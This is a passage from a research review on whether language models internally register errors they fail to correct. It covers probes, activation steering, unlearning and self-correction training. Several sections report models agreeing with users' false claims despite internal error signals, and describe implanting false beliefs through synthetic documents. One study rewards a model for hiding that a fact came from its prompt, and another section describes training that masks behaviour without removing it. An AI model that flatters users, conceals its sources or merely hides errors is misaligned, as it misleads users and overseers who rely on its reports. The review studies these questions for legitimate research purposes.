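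Yang and Jia trained linear probes on 2,400 general-knowledge examples with right and wrong answers, then applied them to the model's activations just after each of its own answers. The probes predicted poorly whether an answer was right, but much better whether the model would retract it. Yang and Jia conclude that the probes detect a *momentary belief*, the model's assessment of its answer as it gives it, which can conflict with what it says in reply to separate questions. On this account, the model keeps a wrong answer because it represents the answer as right at that moment, not because it is holding back a correction.

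They tested this by activation steering. The steering direction was the average difference between activations for right and wrong answers, and they applied it only at the end of each new answer. Steering toward "wrong", which should make the model represent the answer as wrong, raised the retraction rate above 70% in all three models. Steering toward "right" brought it close to zero. These rates cover both right and wrong answers, and the results differ when the two are separated. The table gives Llama's results on the birthplace questions. The last column is calculated from the published precision figures by assuming that half of the 1,202 answers were right, which is almost exactly consistent with those figures.

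| Condition | Wrong answers retracted | Right answers retracted |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 26% | 3% |
| "is" added | 57% | 12% |
| "is" added, steered toward "wrong" | 97% | 96% |
| "is" added, steered toward "right" | 32% | 0.5% |
| Fine-tuned to retract | 85% | 24% |

Steering toward "wrong" made Llama retract nearly all its answers, so it did not help the model find its mistakes. This result is good evidence that the direction affects retraction, but the direction could represent confidence in the last answer rather than a judgement about that particular answer. Llama separated right from wrong answers much better when it simply had to continue.

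Yang and Jia also looked at how the steering worked. *Attention* lets a model use earlier words when it processes later ones. Attention weights determine how much each earlier word counts, and attention values determine what information it contributes. They copied either the weights or the values from a steered run into an unsteered one, a method called *patching*. Copying the values raised the retraction rate for wrong answers from 57% to 98%, while copying the weights from selected parts of the model raised it only to 59%. Steering therefore worked mostly by changing the information the answer contributed to later words.

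Fine-tuning, or further training, was more useful. The researchers trained Llama to add "is the correct answer" after right answers and "is not the correct answer" after wrong ones. The original probes then separated its right and wrong answers better, and the original steering direction still controlled retraction. Both results fit the explanation that training made the internal signal more accurate. The model's retractions became less reliable on the birthplace questions, though, because it now took back about a quarter of its right answers.

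The training set had fewer than 2,000 examples, and the test questions were different, so training probably didn't teach the model where all these politicians were born. More likely, it taught the model to use information it already had. If so, the model had the relevant fact when it answered wrongly but did not use it to check its answer, so it was not withholding a correction.

### False claims that come from the user

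Chen and colleagues, who showed that false claims went uncorrected when users put them inside work requests, found evidence of a different problem. They examined 134 false claims that Qwen3.5-9B corrected when each was presented alone but accepted inside a work request. If the work request had kept the model from registering the error, the model should have processed the words of the claim differently in the two settings.

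The model processed the false claims almost identically whether they appeared on their own or inside a work request. Its activations for the words of the claims had a *cosine similarity* above 0.99 at every layer, where 1 means that two lists of activations point in the same direction and 0 means that they are at right angles. The claims' perplexity, which is higher when the model gives the words a lower probability, was also strongly correlated between the two settings (0.96).

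The difference appeared at the end of the prompt, just before the model replies. Activations there for the false claim alone and for the same claim inside a work request overlapped in layers 3 to 7, were furthest apart in layers 11 to 23, and moved slightly closer afterwards. Attention to the claim inside a work request was about 0.6 times as strong as attention to the claim alone in the early layers, and 2 to 2.3 times as strong in the late layers. Chen and colleagues infer that the model registers the error throughout, but settles on going along with the request in the middle layers, when its attention to the claim is low.

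In the steering experiment, adding the correction direction worked best at layer 11, which supports the importance of the middle layers. At best, steering raised the correction rate to 58.2%, compared with 20.5% for an instruction to check facts and 10% for a random direction. But it also lowered the model's accuracy on a general test of knowledge and reasoning from 78% to 61%, so it did more than release suppressed corrections.

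The evidence that the model registers the error is weaker. The first two measurements both compare a false claim with the same claim in another setting, so they would give the same result if the model processed the words identically and did not register the error either time. The model does correct the claim when it stands alone, but it may detect that the claim is false only when it starts to prepare a reply, which is where the two settings diverge. A high correlation also doesn't mean that the claims were equally surprising to the model in both settings, because the correlation would be perfect even if every claim were exactly half as surprising inside a work request.

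A better test would compare the false claims with true versions. If the model's activations separate "Einstein won the Nobel Prize for relativity" from "Einstein won the Nobel Prize for the photoelectric effect" equally well when each claim stands alone and when it appears inside a work request, the model is registering the difference in both settings.

The middle layers present a similar difficulty. A work request contains instructions that the bare claim lacks, so activations at the end of the prompt would differ even if the model hadn't decided whether to correct anything. The correction direction came from the same comparison, so it may partly represent the absence of a work request. Adding this direction could make the model reply as though the user had sent only the claim.

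### Different errors and different measurements

Yang and Jia considered whether models recognise their own wrong answers but don't say so, and concluded instead that models momentarily believe those answers. Chen and colleagues accept much the same explanation that Yang and Jia rejected, but for users' false claims. Both could be right, because models' errors and users' errors differ in more than who made them.

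Qwen3.5-9B corrected 97% of the users' claims when they stood alone, so reading one was usually enough to prompt a correction. Yang and Jia's models, however, had to give a name, then recall where the person was born and compare that with the question. A model can fail to make that comparison even when it has both facts.

A model's own errors are also selected, because it tends to choose words to which it assigns high probability. The errors that reach its answer are therefore disproportionately ones that didn't look wrong as it produced them. The same kind of selection made models seem so bad at correcting their natural errors. A user's false claim has not been selected this way, so it may look wrong immediately.

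The studies also measured different things. Yang and Jia used a probe trained to separate right answers from wrong ones, whereas Chen and colleagues measured similarity and surprise. Yang and Jia report that their probe predicted retraction much better than a model's uncertainty did. Uncertainty isn't the same as surprise, but this result is a reason to doubt that the model has classified a surprising claim as false.

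One experiment could settle the matter. Researchers would put "Hillary Clinton was born in New York City" in a user's message, in a work request, and in the model's own reply, along with true statements of the same form, and apply the same probe in all three places. If the probe classified the statement as false in the work request and as true in the model's reply, both accounts would be correct. The researchers would have to check the probe separately in each place, since Tsui's conversational-role direction shows that activations also depend on whose turn it is.

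### Components that affect agreement

Sycophancy raises the same question, because a model that accepts a user's wrong answer may have missed the mistake, or may have registered it and agreed anyway. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) uses a study of *attention heads* to argue for the second explanation. Attention heads are small units, many in each layer, that move information from earlier words to later ones.

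Pandey measured how much each attention head's output changed when a user stated a wrong opinion about a trivia question instead of a right one. He then used different questions to measure how much it changed when a statement was false instead of true. In Gemma-2-2B, which has 208 heads, 13 of the 15 heads whose output changed most were the same in both measurements. Random selection would give about one shared head. Across twelve models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, the median overlap was 67%.

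Silencing the shared heads in Gemma-2-2B raised its rate of sycophantic agreement from 28% to 81%, while its accuracy in judging facts went from 69% to 70%. The heads therefore seem to help the model avoid agreeing with a user's mistake, and the model can judge facts without them. Accuracy also stayed at 50% in Qwen3-8B, but this result is less informative because guessing would give 50% on a balanced true-or-false test.

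Pandey concludes that these models register the error when they agree with a false statement, but the measurements do not quite establish this. They average over all the prompts with wrong opinions, including those where the model did not agree. For Gemma, that was 72% of them, so the average could show a strong error signal even if the signal was absent whenever Gemma agreed. Measuring the signal only where the model agreed with a wrong opinion, and comparing it with cases where the user was right, would test the conclusion more directly.

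In models with 70 billion weights, silencing the heads did not have the same effect, probably because other components can do the same work. Stronger interventions still had that effect. Removing the whole sycophancy direction from the activations raised sycophancy by 10.5 points in Llama-3.1-70B and by 27 points in Llama-3.3-70B, which has the same original training but newer post-training. The newer model was much less sycophantic before the intervention (3.5% compared with 39%), and it retained most of the shared heads.

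Pandey describes this as training that hides the circuit without removing it. But silencing these heads makes a small model more sycophantic, so they are not a source of sycophancy that training would need to remove. A model that resists users' mistakes would probably keep these heads and perhaps depend on them more. Their survival does show that the newer model's resistance is fragile if someone can alter its activations.

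Matters of opinion involve some of the same attention heads as factual questions, but a nearly unrelated direction in the activations. This is evidence against a single internal signal for disagreement with the user. Because the directions differ, results from trivia questions cannot show what happens when a model abandons an opinion.

In *Belief Without Justification*, Noël locates sycophancy in a smaller part of the network. A layer's weights include matrices, large tables of numbers that stretch the activations more in some directions than in others. In ten of eleven models with 1 to 14 billion weights, Noël found that the most-stretched directions of a single matrix controlled sycophancy. Shrinking them lowered sycophancy by 31 to 77 points, and amplifying them raised it by 18 points on neutral prompts. The intervention failed in Mistral-7B, as Noël had predicted from the shape of the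 model's weights.

This is compatible with Pandey's results, because one part of a network can make the model more likely to agree while another makes it less likely. Noël describes a tension between truthfulness and compliance, which both depend on the same weights. That interpretation is reasonable, but making a model defer less does not necessarily make it more truthful. When Shapira and colleagues removed a small number of weights linked to sycophancy, their models also became less responsive to reliable sources.

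*Gotta Catch them all* (2026) gives reason to doubt that sycophancy generally has one location in a model. Adding the directions it identified to a model's activations reproduced most of the behaviour (98% of the shift for one kind of sycophancy and 86% for another), but removing them from sycophantic replies changed the behaviour by less than 7%. A direction can be enough to produce a behaviour without being needed for it. Removing a direction linked to an error would therefore not guarantee that the error had gone.

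### Truth readings that change during a conversation

In these experiments, researchers mostly measured a model's activations on short prompts. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* shows why the results may not carry over to long ones. The researchers gave Gemma 3, a 27-billion-weight model, yes-or-no questions followed by each possible answer, and trained a probe to separate the true answers from the false ones. For each question they subtracted the probe's score for the false answer from its score for the true one, then added up the differences:

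margin = Σ [score(true answer) − score(false answer)]

A positive margin means that the probe generally favours the true answers, and a negative one that it favours the false ones.

The first test was a simple game in which a user told the model that it was "opposite day", and the conversation continued with two examples of reversed answers. The margin turned negative, so the probe classified false answers as true. It had evidently learned something closer to "the answer to give here" than to truth, though the two coincide in ordinary conversation.

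The researchers then trained a probe on both ordinary and opposite-day examples, so that it had to find something common to both. This probe stayed fairly stable on general science questions, but it still reversed on questions about the topic of certain conversations. In one, the model talked about the spiritual power of chakras and eventually called itself a god. The probe's accuracy on questions about chakras fell from 78% to zero, while its accuracy on general facts fell only from 99% to 95%. The probe found no correct internal representation behind the model's false answers in this case.

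Replaying a conversation that the model had not written produced similar changes. When the model read a debate in which two copies of a language model argued about whether they were conscious, the probe's readings switched back and forth depending on which side was speaking. Science-fiction stories that made similar claims had much less effect.

The debate helps explain the partial recovery after the model criticised its earlier claims about chakras. If readings change whenever the model takes a different position, the model may just have taken the position of a critic. The recovery would be evidence of a correction if it lasted after the conversation changed topic and extended to false claims about chakras that the criticism didn't mention.

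Steering can be just as unstable. In some cases, the same intervention had opposite effects on the model's answers at different points in a conversation, so a direction that makes a model more accurate at the start could make it less accurate later.

### Recovery while the disturbance continues

When an ordinary error disappears from a reply, researchers usually don't know whether its cause is still active. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) created errors whose cause they controlled. They used a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that breaks activations down into thousands of features, many of which respond to a recognisable topic. While a model answered a question, they boosted a feature unrelated to the question.

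In one example, researchers asked Llama-3.3-70B how to calculate a probability while boosting a feature for body positions throughout its response. The model began to write about standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote that it had made a mistake and started again. Another model scored the first attempt 0 out of 100 and the second 75.

Such recoveries were rare. Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4% of 4,877 trials and improved its answer in 3.8%. Four smaller models improved theirs in less than 1%. The count includes only explicit restarts, so it misses cases where a model returned to the question without comment.

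McKenzie and colleagues then tested whether the model was detecting the disturbance in its activations or just reading what it had written. They gave an undisturbed copy of the model the off-topic openings as the start of its own reply. This copy restarted in 7% to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2% to 3% for the disturbed model in a matched comparison. About 95% of the copy's restarts succeeded, compared with about 50% of the disturbed model's. The off-topic text alone was therefore enough to cause a restart, and the continuing disturbance made restarts less frequent and less likely to succeed.

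It is harder to explain why the model stays on topic after correcting itself. With the boost still on, its continuations scored 8.7 with no opening text, 30.4 after a clean on-topic opening, and 54.5 after an equally long opening from its own corrected text. So on-topic text accounts for about half of the improvement. The rest may come from the wording of the correction or from something inside the model that counteracts the boost.

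In the probability example, the second attempt included an irrelevant reference to Snell's law, which describes how light bends, and McKenzie and colleagues attribute this to the boost. They also identified 26 features linked to these restarts. The features were 4.4 times as active as usual while the model was off topic, and still 2.1 times as active after it had corrected itself. Setting all 26 to zero reduced the share of replies with a restart from 7.4% to 5.5%, so they contribute to restarts.

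This setup produces something close to a suppressed error, because the cause of the off-topic writing remained active after the writing had mostly stopped. It does not show that ordinary corrections leave similar traces, because the researchers were still boosting the irrelevant feature. The raised activity also has two possible explanations. About half of the 26 features were more active with off-topic text and half with on-topic text, so their activity after a restart might reflect either the remaining disturbance or a process that counteracts it.

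### The case against reading probes as beliefs

A probe may detect the model's assessment of truth or something that usually accompanies truth, such as familiar wording or the answer an assistant ought to give. Good accuracy on similar statements does not show which of these the probe has detected, so inferring a belief from a probe has the same weakness as reverse inference from a brain scan.

One test is whether a probe works on new kinds of material. Yang and Jia note that probes which detect a model's false answers in one dataset often fail on others. Pandey tested probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random example of one kind above a random example of the other (0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect). Probes he trained on sycophancy prompts scored 0.83 to 0.85 on true and false statements in three models, but only 0.61 in Qwen2.5-1.5B. He estimates that a practical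 monitor would need to score about 0.9 and raise few false alarms.

*Not One Belief* also tested whether a probe still works after a user objects. It trained the probe on Qwen2.5-7B's first answers to trivia questions and then froze it. After the user argued for a wrong answer, the probe's AUROC fell from 0.85 to 0.65. Asking the model whether its answer was true gave an AUROC of 0.85 before the objection and 0.86 afterwards.

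The frozen probe's readings rose when the model changed a wrong answer to the right one, as a measure of truth should. But they also rose, by 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1, when the user asked again and the model kept a wrong answer. According to the study, the probe followed *persistence*, the tendency to keep an answer, rather than truth on this model. That name fits only part of the evidence, since the readings fell when the model replaced a right answer with a wrong one, as a measure of truth would. Still, someone using the probe to monitor corrections would have become more confident in unchanged errors.

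On questions the probe had not seen in training, the rise on persistent errors was still 0.32 in Qwen2.5-7B and smaller in Llama-3-8B. The rise did not replicate in the other four models tested, two of which showed a fall. The result is a reason to be cautious about frozen probes, but it does not show that they measure persistence in general.

A probe provides evidence of a hidden belief only if it predicts the model's behavior better than the text of the reply does. *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) found that reasoning models' sycophancy was hard to predict from activations at the end of the prompt, but became more predictable as they reasoned. Probes predicted it better than a text-only classifier in one Llama model, but the text classifier did better by 8.7% in Falcon-H1R.

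Yang and Jia's probe predicted behaviour that it was not trained on, and steering along a closely related direction changed that behaviour. This is good evidence that the probe found something the model uses. But a belief would also guide the model's answers to related questions and change in response to evidence, and neither prediction nor steering can show that.

### Internal evidence that an error is gone

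In the disease problem, a user corrects the model's answer of 90% by explaining the base rate, and the model then gives about 14% for the second disease. To tell from the activations whether the model has stopped making the old inference, researchers would first need a measurement that distinguishes solutions that use the base rate from those that ignore it. A probe for whether "14%" is true would not be enough, because it would not show how the model reached that number.

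Researchers would have to test the measurement on problems with known solutions, in conversations of the same length and with the same kinds of objection. Some of the objections should be false, so that researchers don't mistake a sign of agreement with the user for a sign of good reasoning.

Researchers could then look at which answer the model favours at each layer. Pandey describes work by Halawi and colleagues, who gave models examples with wrong labels. The middle layers computed the right answer, and later layers replaced it by copying a wrong label. A suppressed error would follow the reverse order, so on the second disease the model would favour the wrong answer, 80%, in the middle layers and switch to the right one, 14%, only near the end.

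Such a pattern would be suggestive, but an intervention would give stronger evidence. If a late component is overriding the old inference, blocking that component should bring back the answer 80%. If the model no longer makes the inference, blocking the component may spoil the answer but should not produce 80% in particular. The researchers would also need to block the same component on problems without a tempting wrong answer, to see what damage the blocking itself does. A failure to bring back 80% would be weaker evidence of correction, because other components may also override the inference.

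A model that reasons in writing may do much of this work in its chain of thought, so the measurements would have to cover those steps as well as the final answer. The studies by Yang and Jia and by Pandey come closest to this design because they intervened on the signals they measured, but neither explained an error to a model and then examined how it handled a new problem.

Even a clear result would apply only to that conversation, so the researchers would have to repeat the measurements in a new conversation before claiming the error was gone there too.

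## Training studies: is an error removed or only kept from showing?

Training changes a model's weights, so it could correct an error for all later conversations. But developers mostly judge training by the answers a model gives afterwards, and a model can stop giving a wrong answer while keeping whatever produced it.

Suppose developers train a model that answers 90% to the disease problem on thousands of solved screening problems, and it now answers 9.2% in every new conversation. To find out whether the training removed the wrong inference, they could pose base-rate problems about spam filters or smoke alarms, have a user argue for 90%, and examine the model's activations. They could also train the model further on something unrelated and see whether the old answer comes back. Researchers have used all of these tests, but mostly on facts rather than inferences.

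### Implanting beliefs and measuring their depth

In their study of belief depth, Slocum and colleagues implanted 24 false facts, one at a time, into Llama 3.3 70B. They chose four kinds of fact, from the most plausible to the least:

- **events after the model's training data ends**, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025
- **events the training data covers**, such as the golfer Dustin Johnson turning down a move to the LIV tour in 2022 (he accepted it)
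- **subtle technical falsehoods**, such as Roman concrete repairing itself by absorbing methane from the air
- **egregious falsehoods**, such as gravity weakening with the cube of distance instead of the square

The researchers compared three methods. For *prompting*, Claude wrote 20 persuasive sets of instructions for each fact, and the researchers used the most effective one. For *direct editing*, a program called AlphaEdit altered the weights to replace one item with another, such as changing the usual temperature for baking a cake from 350°F to 450°F. For *document training*, a model wrote textbook passages, news articles and other texts from a world where the fact was true, and the researchers trained Llama on 40,000 of them mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

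The first criterion of belief depth is *generality*, meaning that the model uses the fact in related tasks. For the cake example, the researchers asked the model for smart-oven software, safety rules for a commercial bakery, and an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot its ovens run. Prompting and document training passed these tests for most facts, but direct editing did not, because it often implanted one consequence of a fact without the rest.

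The second criterion is *robustness*. The researchers told the model to answer from first principles, asked it to find the mistake in a text that relied on the implanted fact, and had another model argue against the fact over four turns. The document-trained model was again more robust than the prompted one, and it cited supporting details from the artificial documents.

Egregiously false claims were the main exception. A model trained to believe a false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Someone who tested the model only on the second task would have concluded that the training had failed.

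Slocum and colleagues implanted six false beliefs in Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, and tried four ways to lengthen its reasoning. None consistently weakened the beliefs. One chain of thought mentioned that 350°F was common advice but still ended with the implanted answer, 450°F. They stopped at about 1,200 tokens (words or parts of words) because the model's output became repetitive beyond that. A model that reasons well for longer might do better.

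The third criterion is whether the model *represents* the fact like ordinary knowledge. Standard truth probes classified most of the implanted claims as true and the facts they replaced as false, both after prompting and after document training. Since the model gave up the prompted beliefs when challenged, passing this test is weak evidence that a belief is deep.

A stricter test used a smaller Llama model with 20 false and 20 true implanted facts. The researchers trained probes to separate true claims from false ones, then applied each probe to a fact left out of its training. The probes detected most of the false facts, but after document training they missed every event dated after the model's training data ended and three of the five earlier events. The model may believe even the false facts that the probes detected, because the probes may have been responding to expressions of surprise,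 which were more common in the artificial documents than in ordinary web text.

The prompted models applied a false fact even to tasks several steps removed from it, but dropped it when challenged. A correction given in conversation could behave the same way, so a model that passes a transfer test may still return to its error under pressure. Training on documents can make a change last, provided the change does not contradict too much of what the model already knows.

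### Implanting a falsehood and removing one

Except for those about events after the training data, each implanted falsehood displaced something true, so the experiment resembles a correction in reverse. Correcting an error should be easier in one respect, because a true correction fits the model's other knowledge, whereas the false law of gravity conflicted with it. This advantage would be smaller for an error that many of the model's other errors support.

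The robustness test needs more adjustment. In the debates, the opponent was right, so the models that scored best resisted good arguments. To test a correction, researchers would have the opponent argue for the old error. They would also have to raise some valid objections on other subjects, to check whether the training had just made the model resist any objection.

Base-rate neglect raises a further problem because it is a way of reasoning rather than a claim that documents can contradict. A model could agree in every discussion that positive tests are less reliable when a disease is rare, yet still answer 90% when given the numbers. The generality tests would have to require such calculations. All three criteria also measure how firmly a model holds the new belief, so they don't show whether the old one is still stored.

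### False facts in the prompt

Document training requires a new run for each set of facts. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to train one model that would believe any fact it was given. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false facts, putting each document's fact before it in a special tag. Then they put new false facts in the tag and used the model as an ordinary assistant.

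The main measure is the *belief rate*, the share of responses that act on the fact without mentioning that it came from the prompt. On simple questions, the rate was 0.09 for the original model, 0.65 after training on 100 facts, and 0.86 after training on 10,000.

Some of this rise comes from the model no longer naming its source. In a smaller experiment, the original model acted on the tagged fact 30% of the time, and acted on it without citing the prompt 8% of the time. Training on 40 facts, with 500 documents for each, raised the first figure to 57% and the second to 32%.

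As Slocum and colleagues also found, a fact supplied only in the prompt was less robust than one the model was trained on. A model trained on the specific fact was more likely to stand by it when a user twice said it was wrong. But the results also show that text in the context can acquire some of the depth of trained knowledge if earlier training has taught the model to treat it that way. This worked less well for events after the training data, which were easy to implant by document training. The model had no other knowledge of these events, so it tended to say that it had read about them in the prompt.

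Sutradhar and Roger used a *Jacobian lens*, which estimates the words that a set of activations is pushing the model towards, and counted how often it returned words such as "false" and "wrong". These words were common when the original model processed a tagged falsehood, but in the trained model they were about as rare for tagged falsehoods as for true facts.

Sutradhar and Roger also tried reinforcement learning, in which a model produces responses and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. They rewarded a response only if it acted on the false fact and never mentioned the tag, even in the chain of thought. The belief rate rose further, but they warn that the model may have learned to stop mentioning the tag without believing the fact any more than before. A developer who rewards a model for not showing an error would face the same problem, so after such training, a reply without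 the error is much weaker evidence that the error has gone.

### Toxic writing that training bypassed

*A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2024) gives a detailed example of masking in GPT-2 medium, a small early model. The researchers trained the model to write less toxic text by *direct preference optimisation*, which uses pairs of continuations and makes the preferred one more likely and the other less likely. On 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke abuse, the average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208.

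The researchers had already found some of the weights responsible. In part of each layer, the model compares its current activations x with thousands of stored *key vectors* kᵢ. Each key has a *value vector* vᵢ, and the output is

Σ σ(x · kᵢ) vᵢ

where σ is close to zero when x does not match the key. Some of the value vectors made insults and obscenities more likely.

Training hardly changed these vectors, with a cosine similarity above 0.99 between the versions before and after, which suggests that it did not remove the capacity for toxic writing. Instead, many tiny changes in earlier layers had shifted x so that it matched the toxic keys less often. When the researchers multiplied just seven of those keys by ten, the toxicity score went back up to 0.458.

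That step shows that the vectors still worked, but it did not exactly undo the training, because strengthening the same keys would probably have made the original model more toxic too. Lee, Bai and colleagues suspect that the training method encouraged small, scattered changes because it penalises a model for moving far from its original behaviour.

Training that leaves a model able to write toxic text has not necessarily failed, because the model needs to know abusive language to recognise it. Similarly, a model that can explain base-rate neglect must be able to represent the wrong inference. The test is how easily the behaviour returns, and here it took a deliberate change to the weights. Pandey's results for Llama-3.3-70B suggest that larger, newer models can be fragile in a similar way.

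### Facts that come back

*Unlearning* is training meant to make a model forget something, such as personal data. *SoK* (2025), a survey of the field, separates methods intended to remove knowledge from methods intended only to keep it out of the output.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define removal exactly. For example, if a model has lost the fact that the World Health Organization was founded in 1948, its weights should be the same, apart from chance variation, as they would have been if the year had been 1949.

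Nobody can check this directly, so they used an indirect test. They had Llama 3 8B unlearn a set of unrelated facts, trained it again on some of them, and tested it on the rest. One set consisted of the years in which major twentieth-century events took place. Learning the year of one event does not reveal the year of another, so if the untrained answers come back, they must still have been in the weights. The measure is

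recovery rate = (accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining) / (accuracy of the original model after the same retraining)

For facts from the model's original training, the recovery rate was at least 88% with all three unlearning methods tested. The questions were multiple-choice, so guessing inflates this rate a little. If the original model scored 80% on four-option questions, a recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of about 70%, or about 83% of the original advantage over guessing. Retraining brought most of the years back even when the unlearning was strong enough to badly damage the model's other abilities.

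One of the three methods trained the model on wrong answers, much as document training implants a falsehood. It initially lowered accuracy less than the other two, but the true answers still came back. So a model that gives a new answer may still have the old one. Document training uses far more text for each fact, and might leave less of the old answer in the model.

The result was different for made-up birthdays, which the researchers taught to the model themselves. Recovery rates were below 35% for two of the three unlearning methods. A model that had never seen the birthdays scored up to 31% on them, so there may have been almost nothing left to recover. Deeb and Roger suspect that facts learned in a short extra round of training are shallower and easier to reverse.

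They also tested a model that they knew still held the facts. They taught birthdays to the first half of the model's layers, then trained the second half to hide them, which reduced accuracy from 98% to 35%. Retraining on other birthdays raised it to 83%. The test can therefore detect hidden facts, though it might miss those hidden in separate places.

The wording of the retraining data matters a great deal. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) took a model that had learned facts about 200 invented authors and made it forget ten of them. They tested whether it could still name those ten from details such as a birthplace and date of birth. Then they retrained it either on other questions about the forgotten authors or on identically worded naming questions about different authors.

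The naming questions about different authors restored more of the forgotten names than the other questions did, which is surprising because the other questions contained those names. Unlearning seems to have partly taught the model to avoid a certain form of answer, and practice with that form reversed this. Rewording the questions in many ways before unlearning made the names less likely to return. The names, like the birthdays, came from extra training, so the removal of the birthdays was not typical of all facts learned that way.

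One explanation, proposed in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026), is that unlearning may make a model less likely to express some knowledge while leaving the associated structure intact, and related training can then strengthen that structure again. The theory applies only to facts that a model learned in extra training. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that current unlearning methods tend either to damage the model badly or to leave the knowledge recoverable, sometimes just by emphasising key words in the prompt.

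A model can retain an ability that it no longer shows. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's outputs until the two behaved almost identically. When both were then trained on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster. The result was the same in arithmetic, with a model that had once been able to multiply and divide.

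Copying the same outputs into a new network with random weights worked much better. That network learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. A cheaper version first mixes random noise N into the old weights θ:

θ′ = (1 − α)θ + αβN

α controls how much of the old model the noise replaces, and β sets the size of the noise. The damaged model then learns to copy the outputs it gave before the noise was added. At the method's strongest setting, the resulting model resisted relearning the unwanted material as well as a model trained from scratch without it, and training took 60% to 80% as much compute.

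A stored fact does not necessarily affect a model's answers, however. If a forgotten birthday returns only after retraining, it may have had no effect in the meantime. It would be a suppressed error only if the correction was meant to hold through further training.

Wrong inferences are also harder to test in this way than birthdays. A model cannot guess a random birthday, so its return shows that the model had stored it. Base-rate neglect is an easy mistake to make, and a model could learn it afresh, so its return alone would not show this. The comparison that Lee, Foote and colleagues made would help. If a corrected model relearned the mistake faster than a similar model that had never made it, the corrected model had probably kept part of the old inference.

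### Training a model to correct itself

Other researchers train models to revise their answers well, instead of correcting particular errors. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind introduced a method called SCoRe in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*. They began by showing why simpler training had failed.

The researchers had Gemini 1.5 Flash attempt mathematics problems twice, with an instruction in between to correct any error. They then trained the model on examples of good revisions. One approach used the model's own successful corrections, and another used wrong answers paired with right ones. They also tried adding examples in which a right answer stayed right. The repair and damage rates below are calculated from the published shares of all problems.

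| Training | First accuracy | Final accuracy | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers damaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 9.7% | 30.0% |
| Successful corrections | 55.4% | 41.2% | 12.1% | 35.4% |
| Successful corrections and unchanged right answers | 53.6% | 54.0% | 5.6% | 4.1% |
| Paired answers | 52.4% | 54.2% | 11.3% | 6.9% |
| Paired answers and unchanged right answers | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |
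| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 14.5% | 2.3% |

Kumar and colleagues identify two reasons for the failures. The first is *behaviour collapse*, in which a model learns to leave its first answer almost unchanged. The model that neither repaired nor damaged any answers is an extreme case. The second reason is *distribution shift*. The training examples contained the original model's mistakes, but training changes which mistakes a model makes. As training went on, the model got better at correcting the old mistakes but worse at correcting its own new ones.

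A test on programming showed the same thing. A model trained on paired answers fixed 59.8% of a set of faulty programs written by another model, almost as many as a model trained with SCoRe (60.6%). But its accuracy fell by 1.8 points when it revised its own programs. Tsui reduced the self-correction blind spot by training on reasoning traces, but the test used inserted errors, so the improvement may not extend to errors a model makes itself.

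SCoRe uses reinforcement learning on the model's own current attempts, which avoids the shift. That alone does not prevent collapse, because a model can earn the full reward by answering correctly the first time and changing nothing. So in the first stage, SCoRe rewards good second answers while holding first answers close to those of the original model. In the second stage it rewards both answers and adds a bonus to the second:

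bonus = α(r₂ − r₁)

Here r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The bonus is α when a wrong answer becomes right, −α when a right answer becomes wrong, and 0 when the answer stays right or stays wrong.

### Better corrections or better first answers

On the 500-problem mathematics test, the untrained model ended with 207 right answers and the model trained with SCoRe ended with 322. Of the 115 additional right answers, 37 came from better first attempts and 72 from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones. Only 6 came from correcting more wrong answers, although the trained model had fewer of them to correct.

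Much of the improvement therefore came from the model learning when to keep its answer. Some of this may just be learning to ignore the instruction between attempts, such as "Are you sure?", which hinted that there might be an error.

A user could also avoid the damage by never asking for a revision. The untrained model's first answers were right 263 times. SCoRe's final answers were right 59 more times, with 37 of that gain coming from better first attempts and 22 from revision.

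On programming problems, more of the improvement came from correction. SCoRe's first answers were slightly worse than the untrained model's (52.4% correct against 53.7%), but it repaired 32% of its wrong programs, against 17% for the untrained model, and its final accuracy was higher (64.6% against 56.7%). The test set, HumanEval, has only 164 problems, so SCoRe made about 25 repairs and the untrained model about 13.

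Extra computation does not explain all of the benefit either. When 32 solutions were generated per mathematics problem, taking the most common answer raised accuracy by 7.4 points, while using 16 first attempts and 16 revisions raised it by 10.5. Such comparisons are also needed because Igitkhanian and Arakelyan's small models gained 2.45% just from being told that they were wrong and trying again.

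Later work suggests that first answers and corrections often improve together. *MM-ReCoder* (2026) trains a model to write code that reproduces a chart. One training stage rewards different revisions of the same first attempt, but the model's first attempts also improved. In *R³L* (2026), models reflect on an attempt and then retry it. On simulated household tasks, retries eventually earned 60% to 80% more reward than first attempts, even as first attempts improved.

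A model may also need to be fairly capable before such training helps. *Do LLMs Need Inherent Reasoning Before Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) applied reinforcement learning to models that reasoned poorly in Korean, and they did not learn to correct themselves in that language. Silver and colleagues similarly suggest that reinforcement learning works because it strengthens an ability that good models already have. *Learning Self-Correction in Vision-Language Models via Rollout Augmentation* (2026) points out that models rarely turn a wrong answer into a right one by chance, so training that rewards only the outcome has few successful corrections to reinforce.

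Some newer methods make the source of a gain harder to identify. *A Stitch in Time Saves Nine* (2025) trains a model to decide whether and when to revise while it is still writing, so there may be no complete first answer to compare with the final one.

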